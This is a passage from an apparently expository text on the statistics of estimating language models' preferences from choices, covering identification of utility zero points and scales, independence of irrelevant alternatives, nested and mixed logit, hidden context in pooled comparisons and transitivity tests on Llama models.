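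The researcher can estimate this larger uncertainty by fitting the utilities separately for each wording and measuring how much they vary. Another method, the *cluster bootstrap*, repeatedly draws a new set of wordings from the original list, keeps all the answers to each, and refits the model. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would miss this variation, because answers to the same wording share its peculiarities.

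Both methods need more than a handful of wordings. With three, Buchanan and Foster could show that wording mattered but could not estimate the variation precisely. The researcher also chooses the wordings. If they all ask for a one-letter answer, the variation among them doesn't show what would happen if the AI could explain its choice.

Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness by correlating the utilities they obtained from different languages, phrasings, option labels and other variations. The correlations were high for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which is good evidence that the outcomes keep roughly the same relative positions. But a correlation doesn't change if every utility gap halves. For example, an AI could choose X over Y 88% of the time under one wording and 73% under another, and if all its other utility gaps shrank in proportion, the two sets of utilities would still have a correlation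 of 1.

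## What the choices identify and what they leave open

More answers and more wordings make the estimates more precise, but some questions about an AI's utilities would stay open even with unlimited answers. Economists call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. In the multinomial logit, repeated choices between X and Y identify the difference between their utilities in units of the random error, but not whether the AI likes either option.

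### No zero point without an opt-out

The three portfolios would have the same choice probabilities if their utilities were −8, −9 and −10 instead of 2, 1 and 0, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, gives this as the reason such models have no overall intercept. The researcher can therefore choose any option as the reference and set its utility to zero, and a negative estimate means only that the AI ranks an option below that reference.

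Choices identify only differences in utility, which is easy to forget when the options are unpleasant. Suppose an AI has to choose between a user insulting it and a user deleting its work, and picks the insult 73% of the time. The utility gap is 1. Utilities of −1 for the insult and −2 for the deletion fit these choices, but so do 6 and 5, so the AI could dislike both events or enjoy both.

Adding "nothing happens" to the menu shows how the other options compare with it. If the AI now picks nothing 66.5% of the time, the insult 24.5% and the deletion 9.0%, then the insult's utility is 1 below that of nothing and the deletion's is 2 below. Similarly, according to *ZeroPoint* (2026), when software scores options and can abstain, fixing a zero for the scores affects when it abstains, but not which option it ranks highest.

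An opt-out can set the zero point only if it is neutral. If the extra option is "I decline to answer", an AI may choose it often because its developers trained it to avoid questions about its own feelings. The insult would then fall below zero even if the AI had nothing against insults. An answer of "equal" doesn't set a zero either, since two options can be equally good or equally bad. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let language models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas with two possible actions. It sensibly left those answers out when ranking the models' preferences and reported their frequency separately.

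Another way to find a zero is to offer options together. If an AI prefers a book and a parrot to the book alone, the parrot seems to have positive utility. But this assumes that the utility of the pair is the sum of the two separate utilities, and an AI might value the parrot less or more once it has the book.

The zero point matters to researchers who study whether things can go well or badly for an AI. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) fits a Thurstonian model to language models' choices and reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that locating the zero point took an additional technique. The claim that an AI finds some experiences bad therefore depends on that technique as well as on the fitted utilities.

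Invariance to a constant also means that, when utility is a weighted sum of attributes, only differences in the attributes affect the choice probabilities. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) compares two routes that cost 1 and 6 with two that cost 100 and 105. A logit with a fixed weight on cost gives the same probabilities in both cases, which the paper treats as unrealistic. Under this model, a shopping AI with a weight of −0.3 per dollar would pick the cheaper product 82% of the time whether the prices were $1 and $6 or $100 and $105.

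A *multiplicative* model, in which only the ratio of two utilities matters, would make a different prediction. If an option's chance of being picked were inversely proportional to its price, the AI would pick the cheaper product 86% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* points out that setting one utility to zero is harmless in additive models but generally restricts what other models can fit. The freedom to move the zero therefore comes from assuming that utility and error are added together.

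### Ratios but not sizes

Multiplying every utility and every error by the same positive number also leaves choices unchanged. The AI chooses the better option with probability 0.731 whether the utility gap is 1 with standard Gumbel errors or 10 with errors ten times as large.

Yamin and colleagues therefore fix the size of the random errors and report only ratios of costs. Suppose their method estimated that a diagnosing AI assigns a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed disease and 0.5 to deferring the decision. Costs of 10, 40 and 5 would fit the same decisions if the random errors were ten times as large. In both cases, a missed disease is as bad as four false alarms.

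The researcher can fix the scale of the utilities instead of the scale of the errors. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study choices between gambles and set the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and that of the highest to 1, which lets them estimate the scale of the errors. A utility difference of 5 between the highest and lowest payoffs with an error scale of 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 1 with an error scale of 0.2.

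Chen and Liu also require the utility function to rise with money and to level off as payoffs grow, which rules out risk-seeking. If these constraints are true, they make the estimates more precise. But a researcher who imposes them on an AI's utility function can't cite the shape of the fitted curve as evidence that the AI is risk-averse.

Observing the same AI under several levels of noise adds some information. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) studies choosers whose noise changes across conditions while their utilities stay the same. Such data identify the noise in one condition relative to another, unless the choice probabilities never change. If all the log-odds are half as large in the second condition, the errors are twice as large there. Tripling the utilities and the errors in both conditions would still leave every choice unchanged.

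### Comparing two AIs

In a multinomial logit, the scale of utility is inversely related to the variance of the errors, so a noisier chooser gets smaller coefficients even if its preferences are the same. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that many users of the model overlooked this.

Suppose two shopping AIs choose between products that differ in star rating, price and delivery time, and a logit gives these weights:

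| Attribute | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One more star | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One more dollar | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| One more day of waiting | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Each AI would pay $12 for an extra star and $4 to receive the product a day earlier. The two AIs could therefore have the same utilities, with errors twice as large for AI 2, so we can't conclude that AI 1 cares twice as much about price. We can observe that AI 1 chooses more consistently. When one product has an extra star and the two are otherwise the same, AI 1 picks it 77% of the time and AI 2 picks it 65%.

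To check whether the AIs differ in anything besides scale, the researcher can fit both sets of answers together, using one set of three weights and a factor that multiplies all three for AI 2. This model has four parameters, while fitting the AIs separately takes six. The chi-squared test described earlier for rankings, here with two degrees of freedom, shows whether the two extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would.

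If AI 2's weight on price were −0.10 instead of −0.05, we could no longer get one AI's weights by multiplying all of the other's by a single factor. AI 2 would pay only $6 for an extra star, so the two AIs would make different trade-offs. We still couldn't tell from the answers whether AI 2 cares more about money than AI 1 does, or cares equally about money and half as much about ratings and delivery.

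Running both AIs at the same temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the slope from utility to token score can still differ between them. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by comparing risk aversion, which is a ratio of two coefficients. Pooling answers from different wordings can also mislead. An AI whose answers depend more on the wording will tend to have smaller pooled coefficients, which would make its preferences look weaker when they are only less stable.

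### Consistency and strength

In a logit model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. If an AI picks a holiday over a car 60% of the time, the estimated utility gap is 0.41. If it picks $101 over $100 in all of 1,000 answers, the data support a lower limit of about 5.8 on the gap between those two amounts. The extra dollar therefore appears to matter at least 14 times as much as the difference between the holiday and the car.

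A more natural explanation is that $101 and $100 are easy to compare. They differ only in amount, so random error has little effect on the choice. The holiday is better than the car in some ways and worse in others, which makes them harder to compare.

A third option can test this. Suppose the AI picks a painting over $100 half the time, so their utilities are equal. If the errors are the same in every pair, the AI should pick $101 over the painting at least 99.7% of the time. If it does so only 51% of the time, the errors must depend on which options it is comparing, and larger log-odds no longer mean a larger utility gap.

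Even when the errors have the same distribution in every pair, choice probabilities show which utility gaps are larger but not by how much. If the AI picks X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, the first gap is larger whatever that distribution is. It is 2.6 times as large with Gumbel errors, 2.4 times with Gaussian errors, and 3.2 times with exponential errors. A claim that one preference is "more than three times as strong" as another could therefore be true under one error distribution and false under the others.

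### When the better option usually loses

If the errors are unusual enough, choice probabilities can even rank options in the wrong order. Suppose X's utility is higher than Y's by 1 on average. On each occasion, X's error minus Y's is either −3, with probability 0.6, or +4.5, with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. X's utility is then 2 lower than Y's in the first case and 5.5 higher in the second, so the AI picks Y 60% of the time.

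*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) states the general result, already known to specialists, that without assumptions about the distribution of the errors, choices provide no information about which option has the higher utility. An earlier version of the paper shows that the problem can arise naturally. For example, a chooser might be offered $1 for certain or a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The chooser's utility for money is the amount raised to a power, and on each occasion the power is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. The chooser takes the gamble only when the power exceeds 1, which happens 40% of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the certain $1, because its utility is much higher on the occasions when the chooser takes it.

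Assuming that errors are independent and come from the same distribution excludes the cases in which the inferred order would be wrong, because the difference between two such errors is symmetric. The Gaussian errors assumed in Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model also exclude these cases, even though their spread varies between outcomes.

For a language model, the problem is most likely to arise when a researcher pools several wordings. Suppose X scores 2 lower than Y under 12 wordings and 5.5 higher under the other 8. The average gap is 1 in favour of X, but at temperature 1 the AI would answer X only 47% of the time overall. A researcher who could read the scores for each wording would see that the gap changes sign between wordings.

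She would still have to decide what to call the AI's preference. Economists usually mean the average utility, which is higher for X. But the AI favours Y under most wordings, so Y is the better guess for its answer to a new wording. More data can't settle this, because the question is what "preference" should mean.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the time a chooser takes to answer. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so they assume that response time falls as the momentary gap in utility grows, whichever option is ahead. They don't assume a specific formula for the decrease.

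Suppose the researcher records how often the chooser has picked X, and how often Y, by each moment after the question. If the count for X is never lower than the count for Y, then X's average utility must be at least as high as Y's, whatever the distribution of the errors. If Y's utility had been much higher than X's on the occasions when the chooser picked Y, it would have picked Y quickly, and the data would show those quick choices.

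In the example with error differences of −3 and +4.5, the quick choices all go to X, because X's lead is 5.5 when it wins. The slow choices all go to Y. X is ahead early and Y is ahead by the end, so the criterion is inconclusive. It prevents the researcher from wrongly concluding that Y is better, but it doesn't show that X is.

If the differences in utility are symmetric around their average, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the chooser never compared. Suppose a chooser picks Z over X 80% of the time, and let v be Z's average lead in utility. By symmetry, Z's momentary lead exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. These cases are the fastest quarter of the choices of Z (20% out of 80%), so the 25th percentile of the response times for Z corresponds to a lead of 2v.

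The researcher can do the same for Z and Y, using a different percentile if the choice probability differs. If the time she gets for X is longer than the time for Y, then Z's lead over X is smaller than its lead over Y, so X must be better than Y.

Response times seem hard to use with one-token answers. A language model does the same amount of computation whether the scores of "A" and "B" are close or far apart, so any variation in response time comes from things like server load. The length of a written chain of reasoning might be a substitute, but a researcher would first have to show that the AI reasons for longer when the utilities are closer. With an open-weight model, a researcher can detect lopsided errors more directly by reading the scores under many wordings of the question.

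### Assuming only a median

Some results require much less than Gumbel errors. In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed a method, called *maximum score*, that estimates attribute weights without specifying the shape of the errors. For a choice between two options, it is enough that the difference in errors has a median of zero on every menu. The option with the higher systematic utility then wins more than half the time. The errors can be skewed, and their spread can vary from menu to menu, so the method can cope with an AI that is perfectly consistent about $101 and $100 but erratic about paintings. (It can't cope with the example above, where the median is −3.)

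The method chooses the weights that correctly predict as many answers as possible. In the earlier example with two portfolio menus, the AI usually chose B over A but usually chose A over C. If we take these majorities at face value, the same differences in return and risk as before imply that the risk-aversion parameter β must satisfy

7 − 419β > 0 and 3 − 339β < 0

so β lies between 0.0088 and 0.0167. The logit gave a single estimate of about 0.011. It could do so because it assumed that 15 answers out of 20 show a particular lead for B, while maximum score uses only the fact that B won.

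More menus would narrow the range, and if the menus are varied enough, β is identified. But the error of a maximum score estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as many answers, compared with four times for the logit.

### When more risk aversion looks like less

The way a utility formula treats risk can cause an identification problem even if the errors are Gumbel. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that in standard random utility models, a more risk-averse chooser can be more likely to choose the riskier option.

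A 2015 version of the paper gives an example. A gamble pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is $5 for certain. The utility of an amount c is

c^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

where ω measures risk aversion. (The formula becomes the logarithm of c when ω is 1.) The chooser is indifferent when ω is about 0.19 and prefers the $5 at any higher value. Putting the expected utilities into a logit with ordinary Gumbel errors gives these probabilities:

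| Risk aversion (ω) | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.44 |

An AI that chose the gamble a third of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or 2, and more answers about this pair would not show which. The probability of choosing the gamble rises again at high values of ω because the formula brings the utilities closer together. When ω is 5, the expected utilities of the gamble and the $5 differ by only 0.22, which is small compared with errors of the usual size, so a very risk-averse chooser would take the gamble close to half the time.

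The model also limits how much risk aversion the researcher can find. No positive ω makes the probability of choosing the gamble lower than 0.22. If an AI chose the gamble only 5% of the time, the best-fitting ω would be 0.75, however risk-averse the AI was. Raising the payoffs makes this worse by lowering the limit on ω towards 0.19. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every model of this kind with independent, identically distributed errors.

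Their solution is to put the random error on ω, the chooser's risk aversion. In this *random parameter model*, ω varies from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes the gamble whenever ω is below 0.19. Raising the average ω then always makes the chooser less likely to take the gamble. With data from 253 people, the standard model gave an average ω of 0.66 and the random parameter model gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse people they gave 1.46 and 1.87, which fits the prediction that the standard model's bias is worse for them. Estimates of impatience hardly changed, although in theory the standard model has the same flaw there.

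Buchanan and Foster cite this result as a reason for making utility a linear function of β. In their example question, B's lead over A is 7 − 419β before scaling, which falls steadily as β rises, so two values of β can't produce the same lead. The linear form avoids the problem, but that isn't evidence that it describes how language models weigh risk.

### Beliefs and utilities

An AI's choice depends on what it expects to happen as well as on what it prefers. An AI that turns down a pet parrot may dislike parrots, or it may expect to have no way to feed one. A forced choice doesn't show which of these is the reason.

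Stating numbers in the prompt doesn't entirely prevent this. Suppose an AI is indifferent between portfolios A and B in Buchanan and Foster's question. If it takes the figures as given, its β is 0.0167. But if it expects B to return 9% instead of the stated 12%, its β is only 0.0112. A researcher who assumed that it believed the prompt would then overestimate its risk aversion by about 50%.

The problem is more serious in diagnosis, where the AI has to work out the probability for itself. Leaving aside the option to defer, an AI should declare a disease present when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If p is the probability of disease, that means

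p · (cost of a missed disease) > (1 − p) · (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose the AI is indifferent between diagnosing a disease in a particular patient and ruling it out. If it puts the probability of disease at 0.2, it must consider a missed disease four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the probability at 0.5, it must consider the two mistakes equally bad.

Yamin and colleagues therefore ask each model separately for the probability that the patient has the disease, and use the answer when they estimate the costs. Their results didn't change significantly when they tried other ways of asking or when they checked the effect of noise in the reported probabilities.

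This works if the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose it reports 0.2 for the patient but decides as though the probability were 0.4. The estimated cost ratio is then 4 instead of the true 1.5. Adding more patients might not reveal the mistake. If the odds the model acts on are always the same multiple of the odds it reports, a hypothetical model with the reported beliefs and the wrong cost ratio would favour the same action as the real model for each patient.

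Changing the beliefs directly gives a better test. Yamin and colleagues put the correct probability into the prompt and estimate the costs again. If the extra information changes only the model's beliefs, the estimated costs should stay the same. A change in the costs would suggest either that the model had not been using the beliefs it reported, or that the new prompt also altered its preferences.

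### What each kind of data can show

In the table, "error difference" means the difference between the random errors of two options.

| What the researcher wants to know | Data she needs | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI picks each option in a given prompt | Repeated answers or token scores for that prompt | Nothing about utilities |
| Which of two options has the higher utility | Repeated answers about that pair | The error difference has a median of zero |
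| Which is better of two options that the AI never compared | Answers that compare each of them with the same third option | The error difference has the same distribution in every pair |
| How large one utility gap is relative to another | Answers about pairs that connect all the options | The error difference has the same, known distribution in every pair |
| How the AI trades one attribute against another | Menus in which the attributes vary separately | The utility formula is right, and the errors have a known distribution (or a median of zero, with very varied menus) |
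| Whether two AIs make the same trade-offs | The same menus for both AIs | The same as in the previous row, for each AI |
| Whether an option is better than nothing | Menus with an opt-out | The opt-out is neutral, and the error difference has a median of zero |
| How costly one mistake is relative to another | Decisions, plus the probabilities that the AI reports | The AI acts on those probabilities, and the errors have a known distribution |
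| Whether one AI cares more about everything than another does | No choices of this kind are enough | A common unit of utility, which the researcher has to stipulate |

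## Irrelevant alternatives and mixed preferences

Most of the estimates so far assume that one set of utilities, with independent Gumbel errors, produces all of an AI's choices. A researcher can test this assumption by adding an option to a menu and checking whether the odds between the original options change.

### Why the odds stay fixed in a logit

In the multinomial logit, the choice probabilities of X and Y have the same denominator, the sum of exp(V) over the menu. Dividing one probability by the other cancels it:

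P(X) / P(Y) = exp(V(X)) / exp(V(Y)) = exp(V(X) − V(Y))

No other option appears in this ratio, so the odds between X and Y must be the same on every menu that contains both. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Adding a new option must therefore reduce the probability of choosing each existing option by the same proportion.

If IIA holds, researchers can use utilities estimated from pairs to predict choices from menus of any size. But testing IIA with Luce's original axiom requires data for all possible menus, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes is more than most experiments can collect. An older alternative, the *product rule*, applies only to data from pairs. Under this rule, the log-odds of X over Z must equal the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z. An AI can satisfy the rule in all its pairwise choices and still violate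 IIA when a third option is added to the menu. The paper provides a test that works for any collection of menus.

### Red buses, blue buses and a charity listed twice

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example began with a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added the same symphony under a different conductor as a third option. Later authors used buses instead of music in the example.

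Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then paints half of its buses red, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. As Blavatskyy (2023) describes the example, the car should keep its 50% share and the blue and red buses should get 25% each. The logit can't produce these shares, because it has to keep the odds between the car and the blue bus even, as they were before the painting. It gives each option a third. Bierlaire notes in *Nested logit* that, under this model, a city could raise the share of public transport from 50% to 66% by painting its buses.

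The logit goes wrong because it gives the two buses independent errors. Fares and comfort are the same for both buses, so if the data leave them out, they go into both error terms and make the errors correlated.

An AI that allocates donations could face the same situation. Suppose it chooses a charity that distributes mosquito nets half the time and a charity that plants trees the other half. A third option is then added, "an organisation that prevents malaria by handing out bed nets", which is the first charity in different words. If the AI treats the two descriptions as one option, it still chooses the tree charity 50% of the time. If its choices satisfy IIA and it likes both descriptions equally, that share falls to 33%, and with nine descriptions of the net charity it would fall to 10%. Whoever writes the list of options could then shift donations toward a charity by listing it several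 times in different words.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, argue that whether two options count as the same depends on the chooser and not on the physical objects. They call two options *duplicates* if replacing one with the other never changes the choice probabilities of the remaining options. Two descriptions of one charity might not be duplicates for an AI. If it picks the "mosquito nets" wording over trees 50% of the time and the "bed nets" wording over trees 65% of the time, its choices depend on the wording, so the descriptions are not duplicates. A researcher should therefore test each description against the trees separately before putting both on one menu.

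### Regularity

*Regularity* is the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another one. The bus example satisfies this rule, because when the red bus is added, the car keeps its share and the blue bus loses half of its own. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Caliari and Petri (2025) trace the rule to Block and Marschak (1960).

Regularity follows from assuming only *fixed utilities*, meaning that the joint distribution of the options' utilities doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. If X has the highest utility on a large menu on some occasion, it still has the highest utility after other options are removed. Removing other options therefore can't lower the probability of choosing X, whatever the shape of the errors and however strongly they are correlated.

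Suppose a shopping AI picks a light laptop and a powerful one equally often. The shop adds a third laptop that is slightly heavier and more expensive than the light one, and the AI now picks the light laptop 60% of the time. Psychologists have found this effect, called *asymmetric dominance*, in human choices. No random utility model with fixed utilities can produce it. Either the third laptop changed how the AI values the light one, or the AI isn't comparing utilities.

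The table shows how the two rules differ when X and Y start at 50% each and the researcher adds Z.

| New shares of X, Y and Z | IIA | Regularity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | Holds | Holds | The logit fits |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Fails | Holds | The logit is wrong, but another random utility model may fit |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Fails | Fails | No random utility model with fixed utilities fits |

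With only three options in total, any choice probabilities that satisfy regularity fit some random utility model. With four or more, the probabilities must meet further conditions. For example, suppose that adding Z to a menu lowers X's probability by 5 percentage points, and adding W instead also lowers it by 5. Adding both can lower it by at most 10, because any choice X loses when both are added is one it would also have lost if only Z or only W had been added. If X's probability fell by 20 points, no random utility model would fit, even though no option's probability rose. Gul and colleagues credit Falmagne (1978) with the full characterisation of the choice probabilities that fit a random utility model.

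Researchers who keep all their menus the same size can use a related condition, the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference. Suppose an AI picks Z 10% of the time, and the researcher replaces Z with W. Under the axiom, the share of any remaining option can rise by at most 10 percentage points, because only the choices that used to go to Z have become available. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *'Regular' Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, show that the axiom implies regularity but not the reverse.

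An AI that violates regularity may still have stable preferences. Caliari and Petri study choosers who first narrow the menu to a few options and then choose among those with logit probabilities. They interpret violations of regularity as *choice overload*, which can arise because the chooser overlooks some options or can't distinguish well between them. For example, an AI might overlook its favourite product in a list of fifty but reliably choose it from a list of five.

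### Nested logit

The usual fix for the bus problem is the *nested logit*, which puts similar options into groups called nests. Each option's error is the sum of a part shared by its nest and a part of its own. The blue and red buses share a nest, so on a day when buses are unusually attractive, the utility of both rises.

The choice probability has two factors. The chooser picks a nest by a logit whose utilities are the expected maximum utilities of the nests, and picks an option within the nest by a second logit. Write λ for the ratio of the scale parameter at the upper level to the one inside the nest, where a larger parameter means smaller errors. The value of λ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the utilities of two options in the same nest is 1 − λ². If the car and both buses have equal systematic utilities, Bierlaire's formula for the car is

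P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

When λ is 1, the probability of choosing the car is one-third, as in the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, that probability approaches one-half, and the probability of choosing each bus approaches one-quarter. When λ is 0.5, the probabilities are 41% for the car and 29% for each bus.

In the donation example, λ measures how far the AI treats the two descriptions as the same option. If the AI chooses the trees 45% of the time after the second description is added to the menu, then λ is about 0.29, and the correlation between the utilities of the two descriptions is about 0.92.

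Bierlaire fitted both models to 2,544 choices between airline itineraries, with the two kinds of one-stop flight in one nest. The log-likelihood rose from −1,635 to −1,614 with one extra parameter, far more than chance would explain. The estimated λ was 0.55, which implies a correlation of 0.70 between the two one-stop options.

Unlike the ordinary logit, the nested logit does not generally have a concave log-likelihood. The researcher also has to choose the nests, and each option can belong to only one. Gul and colleagues give an example in which an option needs to belong to more than one. A traveller is equally likely to want either of two destinations and doesn't care about the airline. A large airline flies to both destinations, and two small airlines each fly to a different one. The traveller picks the large airline three-quarters of the time when it is paired with either small one,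 and half the time when all three are available. Luce's formula would predict 60% when all three are available.

Their own model, the *attribute rule*, handles this by having the chooser first pick an attribute, such as a destination, and then an option that has it. Both steps use a formula like Luce's. Every attribute rule is a random utility model.

### Mixed logit

The *mixed logit* drops the assumption that the same utilities apply on every occasion. The choice probability is a weighted average of ordinary logit probabilities, each with its own utilities:

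P(i) = sum over types c of π(c) · exp(V(i,c)) / [sum of exp(V(j,c)) over the menu]

Here π(c) is the proportion of occasions on which the utilities of type c apply. When there are only a few types, economists call this a *latent class* model. If the utilities vary continuously, an integral replaces the outer sum.

McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logits can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Utility must be bounded and continuous in its arguments, ties must have zero probability, and menu size must have an upper limit.

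This works roughly because a logit can closely imitate each draw of any random utility model. One draw of all the model's random parts fixes every option's utility. If we multiply these utilities by a large number and add ordinary Gumbel errors, the errors are too small to matter, so a logit with the enlarged utilities almost always picks the best option. Averaging over all the draws gives nearly the original choice probabilities.

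McFadden and Train state that the theorem doesn't show which distribution of utilities to use or how many terms a good approximation needs, and that it doesn't guarantee that the data identify the parameters.

The mixed logit is so flexible that a good fit is weak evidence that an AI switches between several sets of preferences. The fit could equally come from one set of utilities with correlated errors. But no mixture can reproduce the laptop example, because every logit in the average satisfies regularity, so the average does too. A researcher could fit that example with what McFadden and Train call a "mother logit", in which each option's utility depends on everything on the menu. The fitted utility for the light laptop would then no longer describe the AI's attitude to that laptop alone.

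Train notes in a textbook chapter that the mixed logit, unlike the standard logit, allows correlation over time. This lets researchers detect a mixture even from a single pair of options. Suppose a prompt tells the AI to play a *persona*, such as a cautious pensioner. Half of the personas choose X over Y 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 50%, which looks like indifference. But two answers from the same persona in separate sessions agree 82% of the time, whereas an indifferent AI's answers would agree only 50% of the time.

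### How pooling breaks IIA

Suppose a researcher gives an AI two personas and pools equal numbers of answers from each. The weights exp(V) of the options X, Y and Z are 4, 1 and 1 for one persona and 1, 4 and 1 for the other. Each persona satisfies IIA exactly.

When the menu contains only X and Z, the first persona picks X with probability 4/5 and the second with probability 1/2. The pooled probability is 0.65, so the odds of X over Z are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. On the full menu, the personas pick X with probabilities 4/6 and 1/6, which average to 5/12. Both pick Z with probability 1/6, so the pooled odds of X over Z are 2.5.

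Adding Y raises the odds of X over Z because the second persona now mostly chooses Y. Most of the remaining choices of X and Z come from the first persona, which strongly prefers X. Regularity still holds, as it must, because X's share falls from 65% to 42% and Z's from 35% to 17%.

The researcher would notice nothing wrong in the pairwise choices. X and Y split their choices evenly, and each beats Z 65% of the time, so the product rule holds and a Bradley-Terry model fits the pairs exactly. But the model predicts that Z gets 21% of the choices on the full menu, and Z actually gets 17%.

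Finding such a violation by counting answers takes a lot of data. The researcher would need about 1,100 answers to each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.86 and 2.5 at the 5% significance level. Luce concluded in 1959 that a reliable test of IIA requires very large samples. Token scores avoid this problem, and Buchanan and Foster have measured how well their twelve models satisfy IIA.

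Different wordings have the same effect as different personas if the AI's utilities change with the wording. The different chains of reasoning that an AI writes in response to a single prompt can also have this effect. It is therefore important to test IIA separately for each persona and wording. If IIA holds for every persona and fails only in the pooled data, the researcher can fit one logit per persona instead of a more complicated model. If it also fails within a persona, the cause could be duplicates, hidden reasoning or a real effect of the menu.

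### What pooled pairs estimate

Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to pooled answers still produces a utility for every option. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what these utilities mean. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as which persona answered.

They prove that, with unlimited answers about pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted utilities rank the options by their *Borda count*. This is an option's average probability of winning against the other options, and voting theorists have long studied a rule of the same name. The result follows because the fitted model matches each option's actual number of wins. If every pair appears equally often, an option's expected wins rise with its fitted utility, so the option with more wins must get the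 higher utility. (A small penalty for large utilities doesn't change the order.)

The Borda order can contradict direct comparisons. Suppose 60% of an AI's personas rank the options X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, with no random error. X beats each of the other options 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its count is 0.7. The fitted utilities are 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. The model therefore predicts that X beats Y 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

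If the researcher had left Z out of the study, X would have had the higher fitted utility. The order of two options by fitted utility can therefore depend on which other options the researcher included.

The fitted order can also depend on how often the researcher asked about each pair. If the question about X and Y appears ten times as often as the other two, the order reverses and X comes first. Asking about some pairs more often would affect only the precision of the estimates if the choices followed a true logit, but with a mixture it changes what the researcher is estimating. This is a concern for active selection, which samples close pairs more often.

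Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the Borda count with average utility. An option's Borda count is its average percentile among the options across contexts, so a very strong preference in a few contexts counts for little. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The fitted utilities therefore favour leaving the grant out, although mentioning it helps poorer students far more than it bothers the others.

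The two orders generally agree if errors are independent and identically distributed, as is usually assumed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

They do offer a way to detect hidden context. One version of their method uses the same Thurstonian formula as Mazeika and colleagues, with a separate variance for each option. They tried it on human ratings of chatbot replies, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The replies' mean utilities accounted for 89% of the variance in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but 53% when they combined the two. A large fitted variance for an option might therefore mean that the AI values it differently under different wordings or personas, rather than that the AI is uncertain about it.

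### Transitivity tests on Llama models

Pooling can also produce cycles like those that Chawla and colleagues found, even when every persona has a consistent ranking. If one-third of an AI's personas rank three options A, B, C, one-third rank them B, C, A and one-third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested language models against two definitions of transitivity that treat this case differently. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The three groups of personas violate this. Under the *mixture model*, the AI draws a complete ranking at random for each choice. For up to five options, this is equivalent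 to requiring that, for any three of them,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The personas satisfy this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, even though they violate weak stochastic transitivity. An AI with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not fit the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2.

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now mainly of historical interest. The models chose between gambles from five sets that psychologists had designed to provoke intransitive choices in people. Each set had five gambles, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders and six formats with ten random seeds, collecting 60,000 answers in total. For each combination of Llama version, gamble set and format, they compared each definition with an unrestricted model.

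Of the 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have caused the violations but say they can't establish this.

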